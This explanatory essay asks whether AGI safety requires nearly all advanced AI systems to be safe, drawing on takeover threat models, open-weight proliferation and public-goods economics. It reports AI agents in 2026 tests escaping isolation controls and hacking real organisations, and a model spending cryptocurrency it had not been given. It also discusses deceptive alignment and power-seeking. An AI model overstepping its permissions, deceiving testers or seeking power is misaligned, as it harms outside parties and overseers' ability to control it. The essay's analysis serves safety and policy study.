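# Does AGI safety require nearly all advanced AI systems to be safe, and what control would that take?

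## What does it mean to say that nearly all advanced AI must be safe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including tasks new to it. Much research on AGI safety is about how the developers of a single system could get it to behave as they intend, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded. The near-universal safety claim is that avoiding catastrophe requires nearly all advanced AI systems to be safe, or at least unable to do great harm. If it is right, one careful laboratory cannot solve the problem alone, and governments have to decide who may build advanced AI and who may run it.

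Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy gave an early statement of this requirement in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI published in *Physica Scripta*. After explaining how AGIs might harm people, they added what they described as a frequently forgotten point, that "it is not enough to ensure that only some AGIs are safe". They wrote that a proposal also needs a mechanism to make sure that most AGIs, or perhaps nearly all, are "either created safe or prevented from doing considerable harm".

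They wrote two sentences about this and did not argue for it there. They also did not choose between "most" and "nearly all". If there were a hundred AGIs, fifty-one safe ones would be "most" but far from "nearly all".

### Building systems safe, or preventing the harm

An advanced AI can be safe in two ways. Its developers can build it so that it does no grave harm even when it could. Or the system itself may be dangerous, but something outside it limits the harm, such as a locked-down computer, a law enforced by police, other AIs, or a well-defended target. Sotala and Yampolskiy used "safe AGI" to mean an AGI that respects human values, and they included only values that nearly everybody shares, for instance that destroying humanity or forcibly reprogramming people's brains would be bad.

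Much of the later dispute is about which branch can be relied on, and the survey already contains an early version of it. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people need not care much what AGIs value, so long as AGIs are law-abiding enough to respect human property. That scheme relies almost entirely on preventing harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that some AGIs may never become cooperative, whatever the legal environment, so such a society needs strong enforcement. Once AGIs hold great power, humans cannot enforce the law alone. They would need help from other AGIs, and somebody would have to build those safe first. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave much the same answer to the AI researchers J. Storrs Hall and Ben Goertzel, who had proposed that AGIs could police one another. They replied that this may catch a stray system but does not help if most AGIs have flawed programming.

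Sotala and Yampolskiy put their main hope in research on how to build AGI safely, but one team knowing how to do this doesn't stop another from building an unsafe AGI. They conceded that several methods they liked have this limitation, such as confining an AGI or letting it only answer questions. Confinement would solve the general problem only if every successful AGI project adopted it, at least until safe AGIs existed. Getting every project to adopt a method takes global regulation (they discuss mass surveillance as one means), because a single uncooperative nation might be enough to bring on a catastrophe. They supported regulation but admitted that practical hurdles might make it infeasible.

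There is also a more basic problem with building safe systems. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that nobody knew how to make an AGI behave morally, or even as its makers intend. While that remains true, the only ways to satisfy the claim are to keep unsafe systems from doing harm or not to build AGI at all. Not building AGI satisfies the claim trivially, because there would be no unsafe AGIs.

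### The terms

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Advanced AI" covers superintelligence and AGI, and in much of the policy debate it also includes the strongest current systems. These categories don't have sharp boundaries. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguished AGI sharply from narrow AI, which handles one domain such as chess, but said they did so only for simplicity. They also reported Goertzel's view that no clear division exists and that attempts to define one have failed. Researchers can work without a clear division, but legislators who want to regulate AGI need one because courts have to know which systems the law covers.

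How many systems must be safe also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy used *catastrophic risk* for something that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and *existential risk* for something that threatens human extinction. One person with an AI's help could conceivably start a pandemic that kills ten million. Killing everyone is much harder, and perhaps few systems could do it. Someone who fears only extinction can therefore tolerate more unsafe systems than someone who wants to rule out any disaster that kills ten million or more.

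A system can be unsafe through misalignment or misuse. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines it more broadly as a tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users or society as a whole. Misuse means that a person uses an AI to do harm, and the AI may be working exactly as designed. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote mainly about AGIs that do damage although their owners mean well. People who claim today that nearly all advanced AI must be safe usually mean safe from both dangers, which is a stricter standard for designers to meet. A system that obeys its user perfectly is aligned with that user, but it is still unsafe if the user wants to poison a city's water.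 To count as safe, it has to refuse some requests and keep refusing them even when people try to remove that behavior.

Open-weight models make that last condition hard to meet. A model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets by training it on data. A company that sells access to a *closed* model keeps the weights on its own computers and can add safeguards or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it, or train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

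Regulators also want to identify powerful models, preferably before they are built. Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calls it a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Compute measures capability only indirectly, but it is convenient for lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, when nobody yet knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

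### Three readings of the claim

People who say that nearly all advanced AI must be safe may have quite different worlds in mind.

One reading is that every advanced system must be aligned. If an American company, a Chinese company and a defence ministry each trained an AGI, all three systems would refuse to design a pandemic virus, no matter who asked. Governments would then have no particular reason to limit how many people own an AGI. They would need a working alignment method, a law requiring every developer to use it, and tests that can detect a system that only appears to comply. They would have to repeat the tests whenever somebody modified a model. Passing a law cannot produce the alignment method, so achieving this depends more on a scientific result than on political will.

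A looser version tolerates unsafe systems as long as they are weak. Anyone may keep a chatbot that insults people or helps with a clumsy fraud on their laptop, but a developer who wants to train a far more capable system needs a licence and has to show that the result will be safe. Governments have to set the capability limit, find whoever crosses it, and be able to stop them in every country where someone might try. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar early proposal by Wilson, who recommended a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave reasonable cause for concern. If it did, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily ban it.

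On another reading, unsafe systems can exist, and some can be powerful, as long as none can do great harm. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and gets a workable design for a virus. DNA synthesis companies recognise the order and reject it, and if the virus gets out anyway, health authorities spot the outbreak early and contain it. Governments would need to protect whatever such a model could help someone attack, and keep doing so as models improved, but they would not need to know who runs which model. Much then depends on resilience (a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm) and on the offence-defence balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more). Where attackers have a large advantage, the defences fail and unsafe systems can do great harm.

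Someone can consistently accept the claim on one reading and reject it on another. A defender of open-weight models may agree that no AI should be in a position to kill millions and still deny that every model has to be aligned. There is already evidence against the most literal reading, at least for present systems. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. These are real harms from systems that are unsafe in the relevant sense, but none has amounted to a catastrophe as Sotala and Yampolskiy define it. The claim is plausible only above some level of capability. Sotala and Yampolskiy's wording allows for this, since it is about AGIs and not all AI. It also allows for a dangerous AGI, provided something reliably restrains it. Their claim is therefore weaker than the slogan "all AI must be safe" and harder to refute.

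### Who builds advanced AI in late 2026

In practice, the meaning of "nearly all" depends on who has the technology. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to a handful of companies and research labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of the leading American developers were each using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of a standard chip, the Nvidia H100. The middle estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error (the range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million).

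Those figures add up to roughly 6 million. The world total was about 16 million, according to the best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so more than half of the world's AI computing capacity belonged to others or was used for other work. That capacity is not necessarily dangerous. Some of it belongs to Google and Meta and serves their other products and their cloud customers. But Epoch AI also estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so the remaining 10 million or so could handle hundreds. GPT-4 is far behind the best models of 2026, so this is weak evidence about who could build an AGI, but it suggests that rules written for five companies would leave out many others able to train a substantial model.

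The strongest open-weight models come from China, where the main developers include Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Chinese models are also widely used. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used in August were open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. American firms, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, also publish weights.

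The website Hugging Face, where most of the sharing takes place, grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, by its own count (2026). Many of the models are modified versions of others. A later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on the site, with around 200 more appearing each day; Alibaba's own figure is above 300,000. Many of these are presumably small models or repackaged copies that pose no threat. Also, not everyone who has a large model can run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running them includes 64 or more specialised chips.

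The meaning of "nearly all" therefore depends on what we count. For frontier developers it has to mean all, because there are so few that a single exception would be a sizeable share. Inspectors could visit every one of them. Among the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, a safety rate of 99.9 per cent would still leave about 150 unsafe models, and no inspectorate could visit the site's 13 million account holders.

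Whether the claim is true depends on how much damage one unsafe system could do when most others are safe, and on whether those others, or society at large, could stop it in time. If it is true, someone has to work out what rules would reach the last few developers and who could impose them on countries that refuse. Rules strict enough to bind everyone could intrude on private life and open research, and whoever enforced them would hold a great deal of power. A person could accept the argument for the claim and still judge these drawbacks too great.

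## Why might a single unsafe system be enough for catastrophe?

The best-known argument that one unsafe system could be enough is about an AI that gains power faster than anybody can react. It has four premises:

1. Somebody builds an unsafe system.
2. The system can gain great power quickly.
3. Nothing else can stop it in time.
4. Nobody can undo the harm.

All four premises have to hold for the same system, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the figure falls to about 6 per cent, which is still a high risk if the harm is human extinction.

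The argument is mainly about misalignment. Misuse could be catastrophic even if the second premise is false. If somebody uses an AI to design a virus and then releases it, the virus spreads by itself, so the AI never has to gain any power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is a general version of this worry.

### Somebody builds an unsafe system

Few people dispute this premise for current systems. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

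Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that even if one careful developer learned to build AGI safely, this would not be enough, because others would soon build AGI too. Suitable computer chips are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader cannot prevent this by holding back, since the others would carry on. Building something weak and harmless would not help either. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, which is safe but would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

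On this view, a careful developer helps only if it uses its AGI to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's advanced chips, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required, not as a recommendation. An AGI that could do that would itself be lethal if its developer had made a mistake.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

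These figures cover only catching up with the American frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The estimates also seem to assume that followers keep their pace after the leader stops, but some followers may depend on learning from the leader's products. On the other hand, six months may now be too long, since Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind.

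In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft backed the call, Khaleej Times reports. None of the five companies is Chinese. Even if all five stopped completely, which is more than Amodei asked for, Scher and colleagues' estimate implies that a Chinese developer would catch up in about half a year.

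The argument also gives developers a reason to build AGI first if they believe someone else will build it anyway. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that this is why he takes part in the race.

However, a follower isn't necessarily unsafe. If the leader published an alignment method that took few resources and was easy to check, most followers would have good reason to use it, since few people want an AGI they cannot control. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if making an AGI safe takes a lot of time or greatly reduces its performance. It is also stronger if many developers judge the risk separately, because the most optimistic one then decides for everybody (the unilateralist's curse). Alignment methods also don't help if the owner wants to do harm.

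### The system gains power quickly

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a capable AI would probably try to gain power, whatever its aim. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the reasoning, extra resources help with nearly every goal, and an agent that preserves itself is more likely to achieve its goal than one that lets somebody switch it off. So an AI that plans well will tend to gather resources and to protect, copy and improve itself, even if its designers intended none of this.

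A machine could act against people even if nobody programmed it to value itself above them, though some critics say such programming is necessary. A system that aims only to finish its task has a reason to take whatever the task requires. In a small example from June 2026, an OpenAI model completed a test by spending money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds. The case shows that an AI can take other people's resources for an ordinary aim, but nothing in it suggests that the model would have fought to keep the money or sought more after the test.

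Software is also easy to copy. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that however much the first AGI costs to develop, copies would be cheap, and an AGI might take over other people's computers to run them. Their examples from ordinary malware include the Slammer worm, which infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Current AI could not spread as easily, because a worm is tiny and runs on almost anything, whereas a model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips, which makes each copy expensive to run. A runaway system of that size could operate only on data-centre hardware, at least until somebody made the software more efficient.

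Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do AI research at expert level, and if it costs about as much to run as it does today, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

If those copies worked on AI research, they could produce a better AI, which would do the research faster still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Its speed is called *takeoff speed*. In a *hard* takeoff, as Sotala and Yampolskiy define it, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. In a *soft* takeoff, AGIs also become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep intervening. Bostrom thinks takeoff would very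 likely last between minutes and a few years. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The philosopher David Thorstad quotes those figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) and argues that nobody has given strong enough evidence for such extraordinary growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so an explosion requires faster, sustained growth. But fast growth often stops. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

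Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they needed enormous increases in staff and money. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that a slow sector holds back every other sector that depends on its inventions. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more effort than the last and the explosion will gradually end.

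Chan and colleagues accept that ideas get harder to find, but they argue that the outcome depends on whether the research workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. Better AI software would produce more and better AI researchers, whereas a new drug does not produce more chemists. They describe the balance with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles.

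Suppose that AI does all the research and *r* is 1.5. After one doubling of effort, the same chips can do the work of about 2.8 times as many researchers (2 to the power of 1.5). The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it sooner, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce grows only about 1.6 times, so the next doubling takes longer and progress slows down. The dividing line is an *r* of 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half of full automation. The data behind this are limited, and the models are simple.

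A shortage of computing power could also easily hold back AI self-improvement, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that self-improvement will die out if thinking and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. A software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and nobody knows how far developers could shorten that.

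Evidence from 2026 answers an older doubt about whether AI could do much AI research at all. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. Several of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so they know these companies well but also have a stake in them.

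Modest gains so far are also weak evidence about later ones. While people still do half of the work, automation can at most double the pace, but once they do only 1 per cent, it can increase the pace up to a hundredfold. For this reason, Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a takeoff could look soft for years and then turn hard.

Thorstad still seems right that there is no good evidence for an intelligence thousands of times greater than ours. But a catastrophe may not require anything like that. An AI workforce that did ten years of research in one year would already be very hard for regulators, or its own developer, to follow.

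Even then, the AI would have to turn its capability into power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power depends partly on what people let the system control. An AI that could run a bank better than any human has no power over a bank until the bank gives it access to the accounts. Banks can grant access gradually, watch what happens, and take it back.

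Physical limits also constrain what a single unsafe system could do, since even a superhuman engineer has to wait for steel. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

Yudkowsky replies that a sufficiently intelligent system would not need our factories. It could design microscopic machines that copy themselves, and get commercial laboratories and an unsuspecting person to make the first ones. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, can largely predict how proteins fold, which answers critics who had objected that this might be beyond even a superintelligence. But designing a working factory out of proteins without years of failed experiments would take much more than predicting the shape of a natural protein, and Yudkowsky's list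 does not show that anyone could skip those experiments.

A more ordinary possibility is that people will hand over power themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect firms to automate whatever is cheaper to automate, so AGIs would make more and more decisions without having to seize power. An AGI could effectively run a company by doing the many small tasks that the company depends on. This seems much more likely than microscopic factories, but it would also be slower, which would give people more time to change their minds.

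### Nothing else stops it in time

A system that got far enough ahead would have what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of the world. An intelligence explosion might turn a small head start into such a lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its research becomes ten times faster. In the six months the rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues think a state could use this effect to turn a modest lead in military research, for instance in cyberspace, into a decisive one.

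Some people doubt that such a lead would be decisive or that it would last. Some analysts fear that AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless by finding its missile submarines or building a perfect missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat these schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal the technology before the leader can benefit much. Theft would help a state that fears a hostile rival, but it would do much less against misalignment, because the thief would then have a second copy of an unsafe system.

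The idea of a decisive lead also fits badly with the argument that the next developer follows soon after. If the first AGI gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it, the outcome depends mainly on whether it is safe and whether its owner deals with the later ones. If the leading developers stay close together, no single system can easily overpower the others, but many developers will each have one that could do grave harm. This slower, more crowded future gives more support to the claim that nearly all systems must be safe, though it may be no safer than a hard takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy note the argument that competition among many AGIs would favour those least held back by respect for human values.

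Nobody can yet test how people would respond to a superintelligence, but several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice when an AI oversteps. In July, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon be comparably capable. The agents took a limited amount of private data. They did not affect OpenAI's customer data, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, according to The Record. If they had altered those models, the damage could have reached many of the people who download them.

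Days later, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found that its models had hacked into three outside organisations (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began and notified the organisations four days later. Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Google said that the model stopped each time it identified the companies as real and that it did them no harm (*How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Eastern Eye).

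Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The government did not learn of this until 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a broader compromise.

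In all of these cases, one company's failure affected organisations that had no part in its work and no say in its testing. Excellent safety rules for their own AI would have made no difference. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, and Forlini reports that most of them happened in May or June but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. These delays are also worrying, because they would have given an AI that could gain power within weeks enough time to do so.

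But the harm was small, and the companies contained it. The agents were trying to complete tests and research tasks, and nobody has reported any of them gaining lasting control of anything. OpenAI and Anthropic had also run the models in their cybersecurity tests with weaker safeguards than their public products have. So the incidents are good evidence that people may fail to notice an unsafe system in time, but little evidence that people couldn't stop a system like these once they noticed it.

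### Nobody can undo the harm

The survivors of a catastrophe that kills ten million people can rebuild and change the rules before it happens again, although the deaths are irreversible. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented disasters from AI-assisted war, cyberattacks or biological weapons. They regard misaligned superintelligence as different because it might kill everyone or permanently take away people's ability to decide anything.

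Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everybody. Scientists usually solve hard problems by getting them wrong many times. If people could retry after every failure, he writes, they would work out how to align a superintelligence within a hundred years.

Developers can learn from weaker systems, whose failures people survive, and they are already doing so. Forlini reports that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems can teach people a great deal, but expects some problems to appear only in stronger ones. For example, testers might catch a weak AI trying to deceive them and believe they have fixed the problem, when a more capable AI would deceive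 them better. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, which gives this worry some support.

Still, there may be no sharp line between failures people can learn from and failures that kill everyone. If capability rises gradually, several serious but survivable disasters could come first, and governments would probably react to them, as Australia's government did to a fairly minor one. In a hard takeoff, there might be no time for these earlier disasters.

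## What share of systems must be safe, and would that be enough?

If one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, the share that has to be safe depends on how many systems there are and how often something stops the unsafe ones. Suppose there are *N* advanced AI systems. Each is unsafe with probability *p*, and each unsafe one has a probability *q* of being caught before it does great harm. A system then causes a catastrophe with probability p(1 − q). If the systems are independent of one another, the chance of no catastrophe is

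(1 − p(1 − q))^N

With 1,000 systems and a *p* of 0.001, 99.9 per cent of the systems are safe on average. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 37 per cent if nothing stops the unsafe ones, but rises to about 99 per cent if something stops 99 per cent of them. To get the same result without any interception, developers would have to make all but one system in 100,000 safe.

| Systems | Chance that each is unsafe | Unsafe systems stopped | Chance of no catastrophe |
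|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | none | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | none | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | none | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.999% | 99% |

Intercepting unsafe systems can therefore substitute for making every system safe, which is why Sotala and Yampolskiy could accept either. If 99.9 per cent of systems are safe, five systems will very probably all be safe, but a million will include about a thousand unsafe ones, and interception would have to be extraordinarily reliable to stop them all. The risk also accumulates over time, because new systems keep arriving. If the world faced a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year, its chance of getting through fifty years would be about 61 per cent.

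Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q*, so we can't use the model to estimate how much danger we are in. The model also assumes *q* is constant, though stronger systems would presumably be harder to stop. Whether safe AI systems could stop them is a separate and large question. But the model's most important assumption is independence.

### When systems fail together

Many AI systems are modified copies of a few base models, so a flaw in one base model may appear in every copy. Suppose the 1,000 systems come from five base models, with 200 systems each, and each base model has a 0.001 chance of failing as a whole. The chance that no base model fails is about 99.5 per cent.

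That looks far better than 37 per cent, although the average number of unsafe systems is one in both cases. There will usually be at most two unsafe systems if they fail separately. If whole families fail together, there will almost always be none, but about one time in 200 there will be at least 200.

Interception also helps much less when a whole family of systems is unsafe. If each of 200 unsafe systems has a 99 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping them all is only 13 per cent. Interception therefore lowers the risk from 0.5 per cent to about 0.43 per cent, whereas with independent systems it lowered the risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Interception could work even less well in practice, because the defenders may be running the same base model as the attackers. For this reason, Anderson recommends in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that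 the AI monitoring a system always be a different model, ideally from a different family.

The real world is somewhere between these two cases. The roughly 150,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face probably share many weaknesses, but each owner can also separately remove their own model's refusals.

Safety methods can also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a developer who uses ten techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing and each enough to ensure safety by itself. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one technique.

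Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as an AI learning early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the second, another AI does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three work badly if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The techniques whose weaknesses differed most were also the most expensive, so companies in a race are unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and experiments could change its conclusions.

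They were considering techniques that a single developer might combine, but the same reasoning applies to a law that makes every developer use one approved method. Suppose there are five developers and any method has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they all use the same method, there is a 1 per cent chance that all five systems are unsafe. If they use five methods that fail independently, the chance that at least one system is unsafe rises to about 5 per cent, but the chance that all five are unsafe falls to one in ten billion.

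Whether regulators should require one safety method or allow several depends on how many unsafe systems it would take to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, regulators should find the best method and require it everywhere. If safe systems or human institutions could deal with one rogue AI but not with five, regulators should want developers to use a variety of methods. A reasonable compromise might be to require every developer to meet the same standard of evidence but let them meet it in different ways. In any case, regulators have good reason to want the safeguards that intercept unsafe systems to be different from those systems.

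### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a *public good* if everyone can enjoy it and one person's use does not reduce it, as with a stable climate. People are tempted to free-ride on public goods, enjoying them while others pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that AI safety has this problem, because a company pays for its own precautions while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

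The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules:

- **Summation:** the total is what counts, as when countries cut their carbon emissions.
- **Weakest link:** the smallest contribution is what counts, as when each family on an island maintains a stretch of the sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.
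- **Best shot:** the largest contribution is what counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

AI safety is a weakest-link good if a single unsafe system would be enough to cause a catastrophe and nothing could stop it. The least careful developer then determines how safe the whole world is. Safety is closer to a summation good if harm accumulates gradually, for example if each badly built system adds a little more fraud. It is a best-shot good if one safe AGI could protect everybody, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hopes a careful developer might achieve.

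How many developers must succeed can also depend on the task. Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem, since everyone could use one team's discovery, but getting developers to use it is a weakest-link problem if one refusal is enough to cause disaster.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models a group that avoids harm as long as a critical share of its members cooperate. This is a weakest-link problem if every member must cooperate, a best-shot problem if one cooperator is enough, and an intermediate case otherwise. Better interception would lower the critical share.

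Hirshleifer found that free-riding is a smaller problem for weakest-link goods than for ordinary ones, and a larger problem for best-shot goods. A family that neglects its stretch of the wall floods its own house, and its neighbours' work can't make up for it. A laboratory that doesn't look for a vaccine can wait for somebody else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them. Hirshleifer thought the result explained why people are so unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

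This is encouraging, but it relies on everybody wanting to prevent a catastrophe and understanding that a single unsafe AI could cause one. A terrorist wants the catastrophe to happen. A developer who doesn't believe that one AI could cause it will not see its own carelessness as a danger to everyone, and a developer who expects somebody else to be careless anyway has little reason to make its own AI safe.

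Blomquist and colleagues discuss another hopeful possibility, that a few powerful states have enough at stake to provide safety whatever others do. That could work well for research. But a state cannot supply a weakest-link good alone, however much it spends at home, because it has to help or stop the weakest developers elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately may make the race worse.

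### Ten careful developers

Even if every developer wanted only the common good, one of them might still release an unsafe system. Suppose ten developers can each build the same unsafe kind of AGI. Each tests it carefully and has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With twenty developers, it is about 64 per cent.

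*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises whenever several people can each take an action that affects everyone, even if none of them is selfish or biased towards acting. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same earlier but had not.

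Their suggested remedies include having developers share their evidence before deciding. Each developer could also demand stronger evidence, because a developer that is alone in wanting to go ahead is probably wrong. In one of their models, a lone decision-maker should act if it estimates that the value of acting is above zero, but when there are four, each should act only if its estimate is at least 1, the size of a typical error.

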